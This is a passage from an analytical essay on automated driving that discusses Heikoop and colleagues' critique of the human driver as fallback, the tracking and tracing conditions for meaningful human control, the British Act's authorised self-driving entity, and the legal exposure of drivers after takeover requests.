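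These figures describe driving while the system is engaged. When a takeover request comes, the driver may suddenly need everything in the Level 0 column. If she has not driven for months, she may also have to think through tasks she used to do by skill or rule. Heikoop and colleagues therefore conclude that relying on the driver as the fallback "appears misplaced".

The numbers are less reliable than they look. The paper acknowledges that some behaviours matter more than others, that nobody has tested the framework, and that the figures for Levels 4 and 5 are partly speculative. An earlier version, *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (Heikoop and Hagenzieker, 2018), described counting knowledge-based behaviours at Level 3 as guesswork.

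Another problem is that the knowledge-based list includes techniques for approaching curves and avoiding obstacles, which driving schools teach. A driver who has learned such a technique can apply it as a rule or a skill, so the situation is no longer novel to her. The table therefore can't show how well people cope with novel situations. However, the argument about the fallback rests on the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, not on the exact counts.

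### Meaningful human control

Heikoop and colleagues asked who could have "meaningful human control" over an automated car. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners argued that a person pressing a button is not enough. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it in 2018.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting or not acting. A car that drives between cones into a lane closed to protect workers fails this condition even if nobody gets hurt, because its behaviour doesn't respond to people's reason for closing the lane.

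The second, tracing, requires at least one person who understands the system's real capabilities and can willingly accept moral responsibility for what it does. A Level 3 driver is a poor candidate because she can't see how the software classifies cones and may have little idea where it fails. Heikoop and colleagues suggest designers or control-room operators instead. They argue that higher levels of automation require transferring responsibility more than control.

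The British Act partly achieves this. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for keeping the car safe and legal on the road. This entity will usually be a company, but tracing requires a human being. Regulations may also require the company to nominate an individual, but that person answers only for the information the company gives the government. A company could therefore satisfy the Act even if no single person both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its behaviour.

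### Blame for a task nobody could do

Critics of the fallback role fear that courts will blame people for failing to do something nobody could have done in the time available. The 2018 crash in Tempe shows how the human in the car can end up being held responsible. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, despite the flaws in its software, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. However, she had been looking at her phone, so her task was not impossible.

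Defenders of the newer laws can reply that immunity, monitoring and a mandatory safe stop remove most of this burden. They are largely right about a driver who doesn't respond, because the car has to detect that she is unavailable and stop by itself. The British Act also protects her if the car stops unsafely.

The reply is weaker for a driver who does respond. If the woman approaching the timber takes over after three seconds, she has only about three more to decide whether to stop or follow the others onto the grass. If she let the car brake, she would keep her immunity for the rest of the ten seconds and have more time to think. Letting the car brake is legally safer here and also a better way to deal with a novel situation, provided the car does brake. She can't be certain that it will, and after four seconds the car strengthens its warning, which encourages her to grab the wheel.

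Her legal position can also be unclear after the car has stopped. Under the British Act, a user-in-charge who voluntarily leaves the vehicle loses her immunity for offences that arise from where it is standing. If the car stops in the middle lane and she gets out to test the grass or to reach safety, a court might have to decide whether she left voluntarily. If she left because she was frightened, she would have a good argument that she did not, but she could not be certain that the court would accept it.

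Supervising drivers have the least protection. The safety drivers in London and the owners of Level 2 cars have no such immunity while the system is engaged, and they must watch the road whether or not there is a takeover request. If a Level 2 car steers towards a barrier, its driver may have one second to notice and correct it, but the law still treats her as the person driving.
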